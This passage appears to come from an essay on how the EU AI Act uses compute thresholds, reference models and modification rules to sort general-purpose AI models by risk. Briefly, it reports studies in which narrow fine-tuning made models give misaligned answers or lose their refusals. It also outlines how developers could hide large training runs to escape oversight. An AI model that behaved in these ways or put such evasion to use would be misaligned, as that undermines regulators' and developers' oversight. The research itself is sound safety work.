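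Alder can do much better by giving both models the same questions. What matters then is how often exactly one of them is right. Suppose the large model alone is right on 6% of questions and the small one alone on 4%:

margin = 1.96 × √((0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²) / n)

With 200 questions the margin is about 4.4 points, and about 960 questions would reduce it to 2 points. If the models disagreed on 30% of questions instead of 10%, Alder would need about 2,900 questions to reach the same 2-point margin. Close relatives can therefore be compared with fewer questions, and they are also more likely to be alike. A regulator could ask for these question-by-question results, since the two overall scores don't show how often the models disagree.

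With 200 questions, Alder could report "no statistically significant difference" for a model that was several points better. The non-inferiority test used in medical research, adapted to danger, would be a better check because it would put the burden of proof on Alder. Alder would fix in advance the largest increase it considers harmless, say 2 points, and would have to show that the true increase is probably smaller. If it used too few questions, it would be unable to show this.

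### How long a chain can become

If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, small tolerances would add up. Ten steps of 2 percentage points each would take a score from 60% to 80%, even though each step would seem small.

The Code mostly prevents this. To become a reference by the normal route, a model must have completed the full assessment, including external evaluation, which Alder's small model skipped. On the more natural reading, a chain therefore ends after one link unless Alder goes back and does the missing work. A provider might argue that the small model had completed every step that applied to it, but the six-month rule supports the stricter reading. If a reference fails, the rule requires the provider to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that the provider's model hadn't completed it before.

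The other route lets models that were on the market before the Code's publication become references without that assessment. The visibility condition still applies, as does the condition that nothing else suggests an unacceptable risk. The statement by the chapter's chairs gives OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the advanced models the chapter was meant for, and all three were already on sale when the Code was published. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into line with the Act. Until then, a provider could base an exemption on a model that does not yet have to comply with the Act itself.

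The loophole is limited because a new model has to score no higher than its reference model. One that relies on a model from mid-2025 therefore can't be much more capable than the frontier was at that time. Differences in safeguards also limit the loophole. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection because it could not rule out a biological risk, so a new Anthropic model with the same scores but without that protection would differ in a known and important way. The loophole is most worrying for propensities, which may not have been measured thoroughly in either model.

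### Hip joints and solvents

American medical-device law allows chains of equivalence findings to grow. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can sell many devices after showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use and the same technological characteristics. If the technology differs, the differences must raise no new kinds of safety question, and the manufacturer must provide evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that officials spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 hours for full approval.

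Devices sold before the law changed in May 1976 could serve as predicates even if no one had systematically assessed them, and each device cleared by comparison could become a predicate in turn. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the predicates of the ASR XL, an all-metal hip replacement made by DePuy, back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the hip without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after unusually many patients needed a second operation. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that 510(k) clearance generally can't establish that a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing the system.

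Recall statistics are weaker evidence against 510(k) clearance than critics sometimes suggest. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that 80 of 113 high-risk recalls between 2005 and 2009 (71%) involved devices cleared under 510(k). But most devices the FDA reviews take that route, so the share doesn't show that a typical cleared device is more dangerous than a fully approved one.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023) reported in *JAMA* that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious kind of recall were about six times as likely to undergo one themselves. Resemblance to a predicate can therefore be evidence of danger as well as safety. Yet a manufacturer's voluntary recall doesn't by itself stop other companies from using the recalled device as a predicate. The EU Code is stricter because it makes providers act when a reference model fails, and it is also stricter about chains of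 comparisons. It is weaker in one respect that its drafters could hardly have avoided, because a general-purpose model, unlike a hip replacement, has no intended use that engineers can hold constant.

Chemical regulators have a similar practice called *read-across*. If a company lacks a toxicity study for one substance, EU law lets it predict the result from studies of similar substances. Like Appendix 2, read-across works one hazard at a time, so evidence may carry over for skin irritation but not for cancer.

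A middle-sized model's general knowledge is likely to fall between that of the larger and smaller models in its family, but its conduct may not, because one unusual step in training can produce something that neither of the others has. A similar difference appears in the solvents pentane, hexane and heptane. Their molecules are chains of five, six and seven carbon atoms. Pentane boils at 36°C and heptane at 98°C, so a chemist could estimate hexane's boiling point by taking the midpoint, 67°C, and be only two degrees out. The same method would miss hexane's danger to nerves. The body converts hexane into 2,5-hexanedione, which can seriously damage the nerves of the hands and feet, while pentane and heptane are much less harmful to nerves.

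For this reason the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) doesn't accept structural similarity alone. A company has to explain why the similarity should make the particular hazard predictable and support the explanation with data, often from a short study of both substances. ECHA reported in 2014 that companies had used read-across for at least one property of up to three-quarters of the substances it analysed. It has also repeatedly rejected read-across cases that companies hadn't justified adequately. Under Appendix 2 a provider is also expected to give an explanation, but for propensity, the most difficult part, it can rely on there being no known differences. ECHA's approach would require both a reason to expect the two models to behave alike, such as the same post-training data and method, and a direct comparison of their behaviour.

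### When a modified model counts as new

Alder's two models at least come from the same company. Often another company trains a model further, for example to answer questions about tax law. The European Commission's guidelines treat such a company, a "downstream modifier", as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

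A third of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Further training doesn't change the number of parameters, so to use that much compute, a modifier would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15.6 trillion. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It states in its General FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

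The Commission made the criterion relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed figure would have covered tiny changes to large models but not large changes to small ones. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of the original compute would be 1.7 × 10^26, about 50 times the substitute. Two companies could therefore make the same change to that model, and only the one that couldn't find out or estimate the original compute would become a provider.

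Orrick notes that the criterion applies only to downstream companies, since an original provider's own changes never legally create a new model. A downstream company's duty depends mainly on compute, but the Code requires the original provider to reassess its model and update its Model Report if further post-training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use materially change what the model can do or tends to do. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the changed version.

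Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines also don't specify whether successive modifications by one company count cumulatively. A company that made four changes, each using a tenth of the original compute, might or might not count as a new provider.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, would measure the change in behaviour directly. Their study for the Joint Research Centre builds on the same four ability scores that Burden's group used to measure generality. Evaluators score the original model and the modified one, then add up the differences:

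d = Σ |original score − modified score|

If the original scored 4.1, 4.0, 4.2 and 3.9 and the modified model scored 4.1, 4.0, 4.6 and 3.5, the distance would be 0.8, the sum of the absolute changes. An alternative formula takes only the largest single change, here 0.4. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up under it, which would settle the question Orrick raises. They leave the choice of cut-off to policymakers.

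Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question. This could reveal changes that don't affect the overall scores, such as a gain on chemistry questions offset by a loss on equally hard history questions. But the result depends heavily on which questions evaluators choose, so they favour ability scores for judging broad change.

Compute is easier to measure than changes in behaviour, but they argue that regulators would first have to test how well it predicts them. Their proposed experiment varies one kind of modification at a time, applies it to several models and measures how far each model's behaviour moves from the original. A compute criterion would miss some modifications altogether. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, can alter behaviour with almost no compute. The direction of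 a change also matters, because adding a skill is much harder than removing one. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg also look beyond compute alone and propose a hybrid legal test to separate substantial from minor modifications.

Like Appendix 2, the Joint Research Centre proposal does not account for a model's propensities. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that these, and therefore the model's risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave it to future work.

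### What small training runs can change

Recent experiments show how much this omission matters. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of one narrow task. The modified model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for enslaving humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. A version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates of up to 50% in some models.

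If each example were 500 tokens long, the training data would come to 3 million tokens. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the one-third criterion would require about 1.7 million times as much. This comparison is rough because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, but no plausible correction would bring the data up to the threshold.

Refusals can be just as fragile. Mark Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2026 that very small training runs had weakened the safety behaviour of 15 open models while largely preserving their usefulness. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 13% to 93%. But Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore good behaviour in a model that had lost it through narrow training.

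These results show that the amount of compute used to modify a model is a very poor indicator of how much its conduct has changed. A test of general ability could also miss the change. On capability benchmarks alone, the modified gpt-oss-20b might well qualify as "similarly safe", and only the condition about known differences in propensities and safeguards would rule it out. The results don't show that most fine-tuning is dangerous, since Betley's group chose questions that brought out the problem, other narrow tasks had no such effect, and Russinovich's group was trying to remove safeguards.

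That condition also refers to what a provider could reasonably foresee. Before 2025, a careful provider might not have foreseen that training a model on one narrow task could make it misbehave elsewhere. Providers that fine-tune models today have much less excuse, and a change in post-training data should count as a known difference until behavioural tests show that it didn't matter.

The European Commission justifies the one-third criterion partly on the ground that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above it will change systemic risk. This implies that the original assessment can cover smaller modifications, and the Code requires safeguards robust enough to withstand fine-tuning attacks. A provider that keeps its weights private can screen customers' training data and test the modified models. If the weights are public, anyone can modify them without the provider's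 knowledge, so the provider can only assume worst-case modifications when it decides whether to release the model. These rules don't require anyone to test each modified copy.

Requiring a full risk assessment from every small company that fine-tunes a model would be disproportionate, and the Commission had good reason to avoid it. A lighter duty would fit the evidence better. A modifier could run a standard set of behavioural tests before and after training, and face further duties only if the results changed.

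### Re-testing after a set rise in compute

Developers have faced the same problem with their own models, because a model changes throughout training and an earlier test result may no longer hold. Several adopted rules based on *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms and data. If a new method halves the operations needed to reach a given performance, a run using it has twice the effective compute of an older run with the same number of operations.

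To give a sense of these intervals, the table below uses the regression by Mertens and colleagues to estimate the score that a model starting at 50% would reach by the next test. The regression used ordinary compute on a general knowledge benchmark, so the figures are only illustrative.

| Developer and original policy | Re-test after effective compute rises | A 50% score becomes | Later versions |
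|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2-fold | 56% | The April 2025 revision dropped the multiple |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4-fold, or after three months | 62% | The October 2024 version kept 4-fold but changed the time limit |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6-fold, or after three months of fine-tuning progress | 65% | The February 2025 version promised "regular" evaluations without a number |

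The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy around risk reports that it publishes every three to six months, and it seems to have dropped the fourfold trigger.

The multiples were based on the assumption that capability rises smoothly enough with effective compute that a model is unlikely to cross a dangerous level between two tests. This was reasonable for pre-training with a single recipe. It was weaker for post-training, which is why Anthropic and Google DeepMind added separate limits for time or fine-tuning. No multiple would have triggered a new test for the changes in behaviour that Betley's group found, because training on a few million tokens barely changes effective compute.

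A more flexible rule lets a developer test when a new training method or tool is likely to matter, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a test is overdue. The European Commission's Code lets the provider choose the trigger, which it must describe and justify. Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests, which it may schedule by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the model's access to tools. A provider that wanted to catch changes like those in the fine-tuning experiments could make every new round of post-training a trigger, however small, and include tests of the model's behaviour each time.

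## Categories as triggers for scrutiny and how regulation changes their members

Developers have used a set rise in effective compute to decide when to retest a model. Defenders of compute thresholds mostly want regulators to use them similarly, to decide which models to examine. Any conclusion about a model's safety would then come from the examination, not from the model having crossed the threshold.

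### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the main case for using compute to trigger scrutiny. They consider it the most suitable measure available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve attention, but say plainly that it shows little. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, and none of these correlations is perfect. If each were 0.8 and each link depended only on the one before, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. By the error formula used earlier for pairs of benchmarks, knowing a model's compute would then remove only about 14% of the typical error in predicting its risk.

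Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks. Decisions about which safeguards the model ultimately needs should wait for the results. Regulators may demand a few precautions in the meantime, as long as developers can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. On this view, Hooker is largely right that compute is a poor measure of risk but misjudges what thresholds are for.

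Other laws use filters like this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. People don't infer from this threshold that a platform with 46 million users is harmful or that one with 44 million is harmless. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site more thoroughly only if it does.

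A filter also has to suit the risk. Heim and Koessler would not use compute as a filter for copyright or privacy, since a small model can infringe either, or for discrimination in hiring, which depends heavily on how an employer uses the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, calls thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises policymakers to decide first what a policy should achieve, and to be ready to replace the measure as well as adjust the threshold. For example, the number of users might be a better trigger for reporting incidents than the number of operations.

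### Eight dangerous models out of twenty

A threshold can be a good filter and still be weak evidence about any one model. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a compute threshold catches 8 of them along with 12 harmless ones:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total | Chance that a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40% |
| Below the threshold | 2 | 78 | 80 | 2.5% |
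| All models | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |

A regulator who can examine only 20 models should examine the 20 above the threshold. That would find 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, whereas 20 models picked at random would include 2 on average. A 40% chance that a model is dangerous easily justifies testing it, but wouldn't justify banning it, because 12 of the 20 banned models would be harmless.

The 2.5% figure justifies examining the other 80 models later. It doesn't show that they are safe, because nobody has examined them and two of them are dangerous. The figure is also above the 1% limit in the earlier example of Kaur's decision rule.

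How far the threshold should guide testing depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose that examining a model costs $1 million and always reveals whether it is dangerous, so that the regulator can prevent the harm. An examination above the threshold is worth its cost if the harm exceeds $2.5 million, since 40% of $2.5 million is $1 million. Below the threshold, the harm has to exceed $40 million. For harms between those two amounts, the regulator should examine only the models above the threshold. The harms that worry legislators most are far larger than $40 million, and for those it would be worth examining all 100 models. The regulator would then start above the threshold because good evaluators are scarce, and the risk below it may still be too high to ignore.

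Real tests are also sometimes wrong. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A model above the threshold then has about an 86% chance of being dangerous if it fails the test and about a 7% chance if it passes. Because 7% is still nearly three times the chance for an untested model below the threshold, a regulator would have good reason to keep watching a model above the threshold even after it passes.

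The example also shows that filtering differs from generalising, since a threshold can be a useful filter even when one model's result is no guide to another's. Suppose the regulator knew that exactly 8 of the 20 models above the threshold were dangerous, and the first three it tested were harmless. The chance that each remaining model is dangerous would rise from 40% (8 in 20) to 47% (8 in 17). In practice nobody knows the share in advance, so three harmless models would usually be a reason to lower the estimate.

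### Rebutting the presumption

EU law has a procedure for correcting both kinds of mistake in the table, set out in the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online edition of that part of the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics".

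A provider that wants to rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities has to supply the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for benchmark results, which the provider can forecast from smaller training runs if the model isn't finished. It also strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, training methods and expected use of tools. The provider's duties continue during the review, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) notes. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the systemic-risk class, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the information turns out to be wrong.

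This makes the Act's claim about models above 10^25 FLOP a modest one, which doesn't require every such model to be dangerous. The presumption can survive exceptions, as long as they stay unusual, because it mainly determines who must produce evidence when the regulator has little. Good evidence about a particular model can override it, but compute still matters because the Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The presumption should therefore be easier to override for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 5 × 10^26.

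An accepted rebuttal doesn't establish that a model is safe either. A provider can succeed by showing that its model no longer matches the most advanced ones, whose capabilities increase over time. A model that could help with a serious cyberattack in 2024 can still do so in 2026, even if newer models are much better at it. A provider can also concede that its model is among the most advanced and argue that it presents no systemic risk for other reasons, but this is harder to show when the concept of systemic risk is unsettled. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty into systemic risk as a legal category instead of resolving it.

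The Commission can also designate dangerous models that the threshold misses. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. In the example, suppose that successful rebuttals removed 6 of the 12 harmless models from the class and that designation added one of the two dangerous models below the threshold. The class would then contain 15 models, 9 of them dangerous, so the chance that a member is dangerous would rise from 40% to 60%. Outside the class, the chance would fall from 2.5% to about 1.2%. Membership would be much better evidence of danger than before, but only because someone had examined individual models.

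### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI, which has the best public count, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It thinks another 22 are probably below the threshold but can't confidently rule them out. Its newest entries date from mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum for late 2026. Epoch AI counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one.

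*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that there were 23 such models at the end of 2024 and forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 5% chance of more than 306. In its median forecast, the total grows by a factor of 1.96 in 2025 and 1.71 in 2026, which gives about 77 by the end of 2026. If that is roughly right, the number of models this filter selects for regulators to examine will more than double in the following two years, leaving them with a long queue.

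Epoch AI's list would be a poor sample for testing whether compute predicts capability. Epoch searched recent releases from leading developers, popular downloads and the top of benchmark rankings. For several models whose developers disclosed too little, it estimated compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch checked it. The list could easily omit a high-compute model with poor scores from a little-known company, which is the kind of exception the test would need to include. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A list based on providers' notifications would be less prone to this problem, although it would leave out models with successful rebuttals unless the Commission reported those separately.

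### Practices that the law makes common

The classification also makes its members more alike by placing duties on their providers. Suppose 6 of 20 models with systemic risk had documented adversarial tests before the law applied, and 19 of 20 have them afterwards. The chance that a new model in the class has documented tests would then have risen from about 30% to about 95%, even if the models had become no more alike in other respects.

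This regularity lasts only as long as the duty. If legislators raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the provider of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could stop testing it, even though the model would be just as capable in chemistry as before. In Slater's terms, the pattern is stable under changes in the models' design but not in the law.

The EU Code of Practice also makes its signatories more alike as organisations. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that they must define and assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A regulator who knows only that a company has signed this part of the Code can therefore expect to find someone in charge of each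 task, but can't tell how well they do it.

Early enforcement suggests that a legal duty is decent but incomplete evidence that companies do what it requires. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks about compliance. Some of those companies may have had only older models, which have until August 2027 to comply, and a request isn't a finding of a breach.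 But anyone who had inferred from the law that these companies had published summaries would have been wrong about all of them. The inference should become more reliable now that the AI Office is checking.

Perfect compliance would make the models in a category alike in what their providers do, but their test results could still differ. If all 20 providers test whether their models help with cyberattacks, some models may help and others may refuse.

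Reporting duties can also create a false correlation between compute and incidents. Suppose that models above the threshold cause ten serious incidents a year in total, and models below it also cause ten. If providers of the larger models report nine and providers of the smaller ones, who have no duty to report, report two, the larger models will look four and a half times as dangerous in the public record. A researcher comparing the two groups would have to allow for the difference in reporting before attributing the gap to compute.

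### Looping kinds and regulatory kinds

Philosophers have described similar effects in classifications of people. In Ian Hacking's *looping kinds*, people change their behaviour in response to a classification, and that change alters the category. For example, a patient may read about their psychiatric diagnosis and start to interpret and report ordinary moods as symptoms, and doctors may then revise their description of the condition.

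Compute categories can loop in this way through developers' decisions. A company that knows about the 10^25 threshold can plan a smaller training run or hire more evaluators, and legislators can respond by changing the threshold. The model has no part in these decisions. A closer parallel would be a model that learned from its training text how "frontier models" are supposed to behave and then imitated the description. This is possible in principle, but any such effect from a legal label is speculative.

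*Regulatory Kinds* (Brewer, 2025), a philosophy preprint, describes categories that don't depend on how their members respond to them. A *regulatory kind* is a socially constructed classification that seems to support reliable predictions because many institutions keep using it as if it did. Brewer's example is race. American hospitals, census officials, schools and courts all use racial categories that are neither biologically coherent nor uniform in meaning, and each use makes the categories look more dependable to the next institution.

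California and New York still use the 10^26 FLOP threshold, although the federal order it came from is no longer in force. Researchers reuse legal thresholds too. Epoch AI tracks models above 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, the figures the EU uses, and describes thresholds as a way to identify models of interest. This reuse is not new evidence that any of these thresholds separates dangerous models from harmless ones, but a reader who keeps seeing the same numbers could easily think it is.

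For Brewer, though, a category is a regulatory kind only if institutions treat it as explaining or predicting something, rather than merely recording it. The concept therefore fits poorly when regulators use a compute threshold only to require a notification. It would fit much better if an insurer charged more for every product built on a model above 10^25 FLOP without checking what the model could do.

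Two differences limit the comparison. Brewer's regulatory kinds have no underlying causal basis, whereas additional compute does tend to make a model more capable. And where the law makes providers test their models, it creates a real resemblance between those providers. Millikan's doctors, who behave alike partly because the same laws apply to them, are a better parallel for those practices. "Regulatory kind" best fits claims about conduct, such as that models above the threshold are deceptive, if people repeat them because of the category and not because of tests. The parallel also concerns only how institutions sustain a category. Racial classifications can seriously harm the people they describe, and misclassifying a model does no comparable harm.

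### Designing around a threshold

Developers who respond to a threshold can make their models less alike as well as more alike. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) predicts that companies may have an incentive to keep models just below the threshold.

One way for a developer to stay under a compute threshold would be to exploit the counting rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer who restarts a failed training run from a saved version should count the repeated work twice, and how to count a model that keeps learning after release. The EU has settled some of these kinds of questions, but each answer can create a new incentive. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the guidelines, providers exclude the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as reward models that score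 another model's answers during training. A developer could therefore shift compute from the main model to a reward model and report a lower total.

Which compute regulators count matters more as training changes. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, since later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported outside estimates that post-training took 10–20% of total compute for frontier models, and that many observers expected its share to grow. If a rule ignored post-training, a company could lower its counted compute by moving work there, without using any less overall. The EU's cumulative count includes post-training, so moving work there would not lower the total.

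A developer might also hide a large run. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe how a developer could split the work among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a small part. The copies of the model have to exchange updates, and this traffic might reveal the run, but new methods can cut it by a factor of up to about 500. In one run over the internet, the copies synchronised only every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try this to escape oversight. Hiding runs this way would weaken enforcement, but not the link between compute and capability, because a hidden model would use just as much compute as a declared one.

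These are all predictions, but it is well documented that capable models end up below thresholds for commercial reasons. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, could outperform many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably below even 10^25. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers have reason to build them even without regulation.

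Companies have also designed around thresholds in other areas. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip limited to 400 gigabytes per second, and a year later the US government rewrote the rule to cover it. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many French firms had 49 employees, just below the 50 at which several labour rules began to apply. AI developers will probably respond to at least some thresholds in the same way.

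A similar cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP would suggest avoidance, but outsiders would struggle to detect it. Epoch's estimates from benchmark scores are too imprecise to distinguish a model at 0.9 × 10^25 from one at 1.1 × 10^25. Its list includes six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, but all were released before the EU duties began in August 2025, so they can't show whether developers have since changed their plans. The AI Office could check for a cluster if it obtained exact figures for models on both sides of the threshold.

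Heim and Koessler reply that avoidance is partly self-defeating. With a given architecture and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable and generally less dangerous model. Suppose that the developers of 4 of the 8 dangerous models above the threshold in the earlier example scale them down until they fall below it. There are two possible outcomes:

| | Dangerous above the threshold | Dangerous below the threshold |
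|---|---|---|
| Before avoidance | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| The four models stop being dangerous | 4 of 16 (25%) | 2 of 84 (2.4%) |
| The four models stay dangerous | 4 of 16 (25%) | 6 of 84 (7.1%) |

In the first outcome, the threshold has made the world safer, even though being above it is now weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. In the second, six of the ten dangerous models fall below the threshold, and a model above it is only 3.5 times as likely to be dangerous as one below it, down from 16 times. Heim and Koessler's argument supports the first outcome when a developer just trains with less compute. The second is more likely if the developer makes up for the lost compute with better data, distillation or longer reasoning. Efficiency gains also push capable models below a fixed threshold, even when nobody is trying to avoid it.

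### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan want legal duties to depend mainly on the company rather than on its models or their uses, for instance on how much it spends each year on AI research or computing. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because their risky products change faster than regulators can define them. In 2025 such a trigger would have covered perhaps five to ten companies in the United States. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep rules about models and their uses but give them less weight, and they concede that nobody has yet found a better model-based trigger than compute.

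Their strongest argument concerns risks that don't come from any single released model. A company can fail to protect a new training method from spies, or an employee can sabotage the systems it uses to monitor its own agents. Dangerous abilities may also emerge during training, before a finished model exists to classify. A rule for the company can cover all of these risks, and the company would still have its duties if it moved a training run across a compute threshold.

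Grouping models by developer is clearly the better way to predict practices. Incident reporting and the security of weights usually depend on company-wide teams and rules, so an inspector who finds them in order for one model has good reason to expect the same for the developer's other models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models, so an inspector who visited those three companies would learn about the practices behind more than half the list.

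Safeguards are less uniform within a company. OpenAI runs filters on its own services, but anyone can run its open model gpt-oss-20b without them. A finding about one OpenAI product could therefore badly mislead someone assessing another. Findings about filters would generalise better across a developer's hosted services than across everything it releases. In the comparisons of released models, the developer was the best predictor of conduct, although companies change their training methods between generations. The developer is a poor predictor of capability, because one company may sell both a tiny model for phones and one of the most advanced models in the world.

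A spending trigger alone would not deliver these advantages. The evidence supports inferring from one of Alder's models to its next, but gives much less support for inferring from Alder to another company that spends as much, since large developers differ widely in how their models behave. "Developers that spend over a billion dollars a year" is a procedurally defined category, like "models above 10^25 FLOP", and would predict its members' practices mainly through the duties attached to it. But it would have only five to ten members, so a regulator could inspect every one and wouldn't need to generalise between them.

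A trigger based on spending can also miss dangerous developers. A start-up that distilled a capable model for $2 million would have no duties under it, whatever the model could do, and a large company might avoid it by moving risky work into a separate firm. California's law guards against the second problem by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates. But its heaviest duties depend on both compute and revenue, so the start-up would escape those as well. A law that applied if either condition was met would miss fewer dangerous models but examine more harmless ones.
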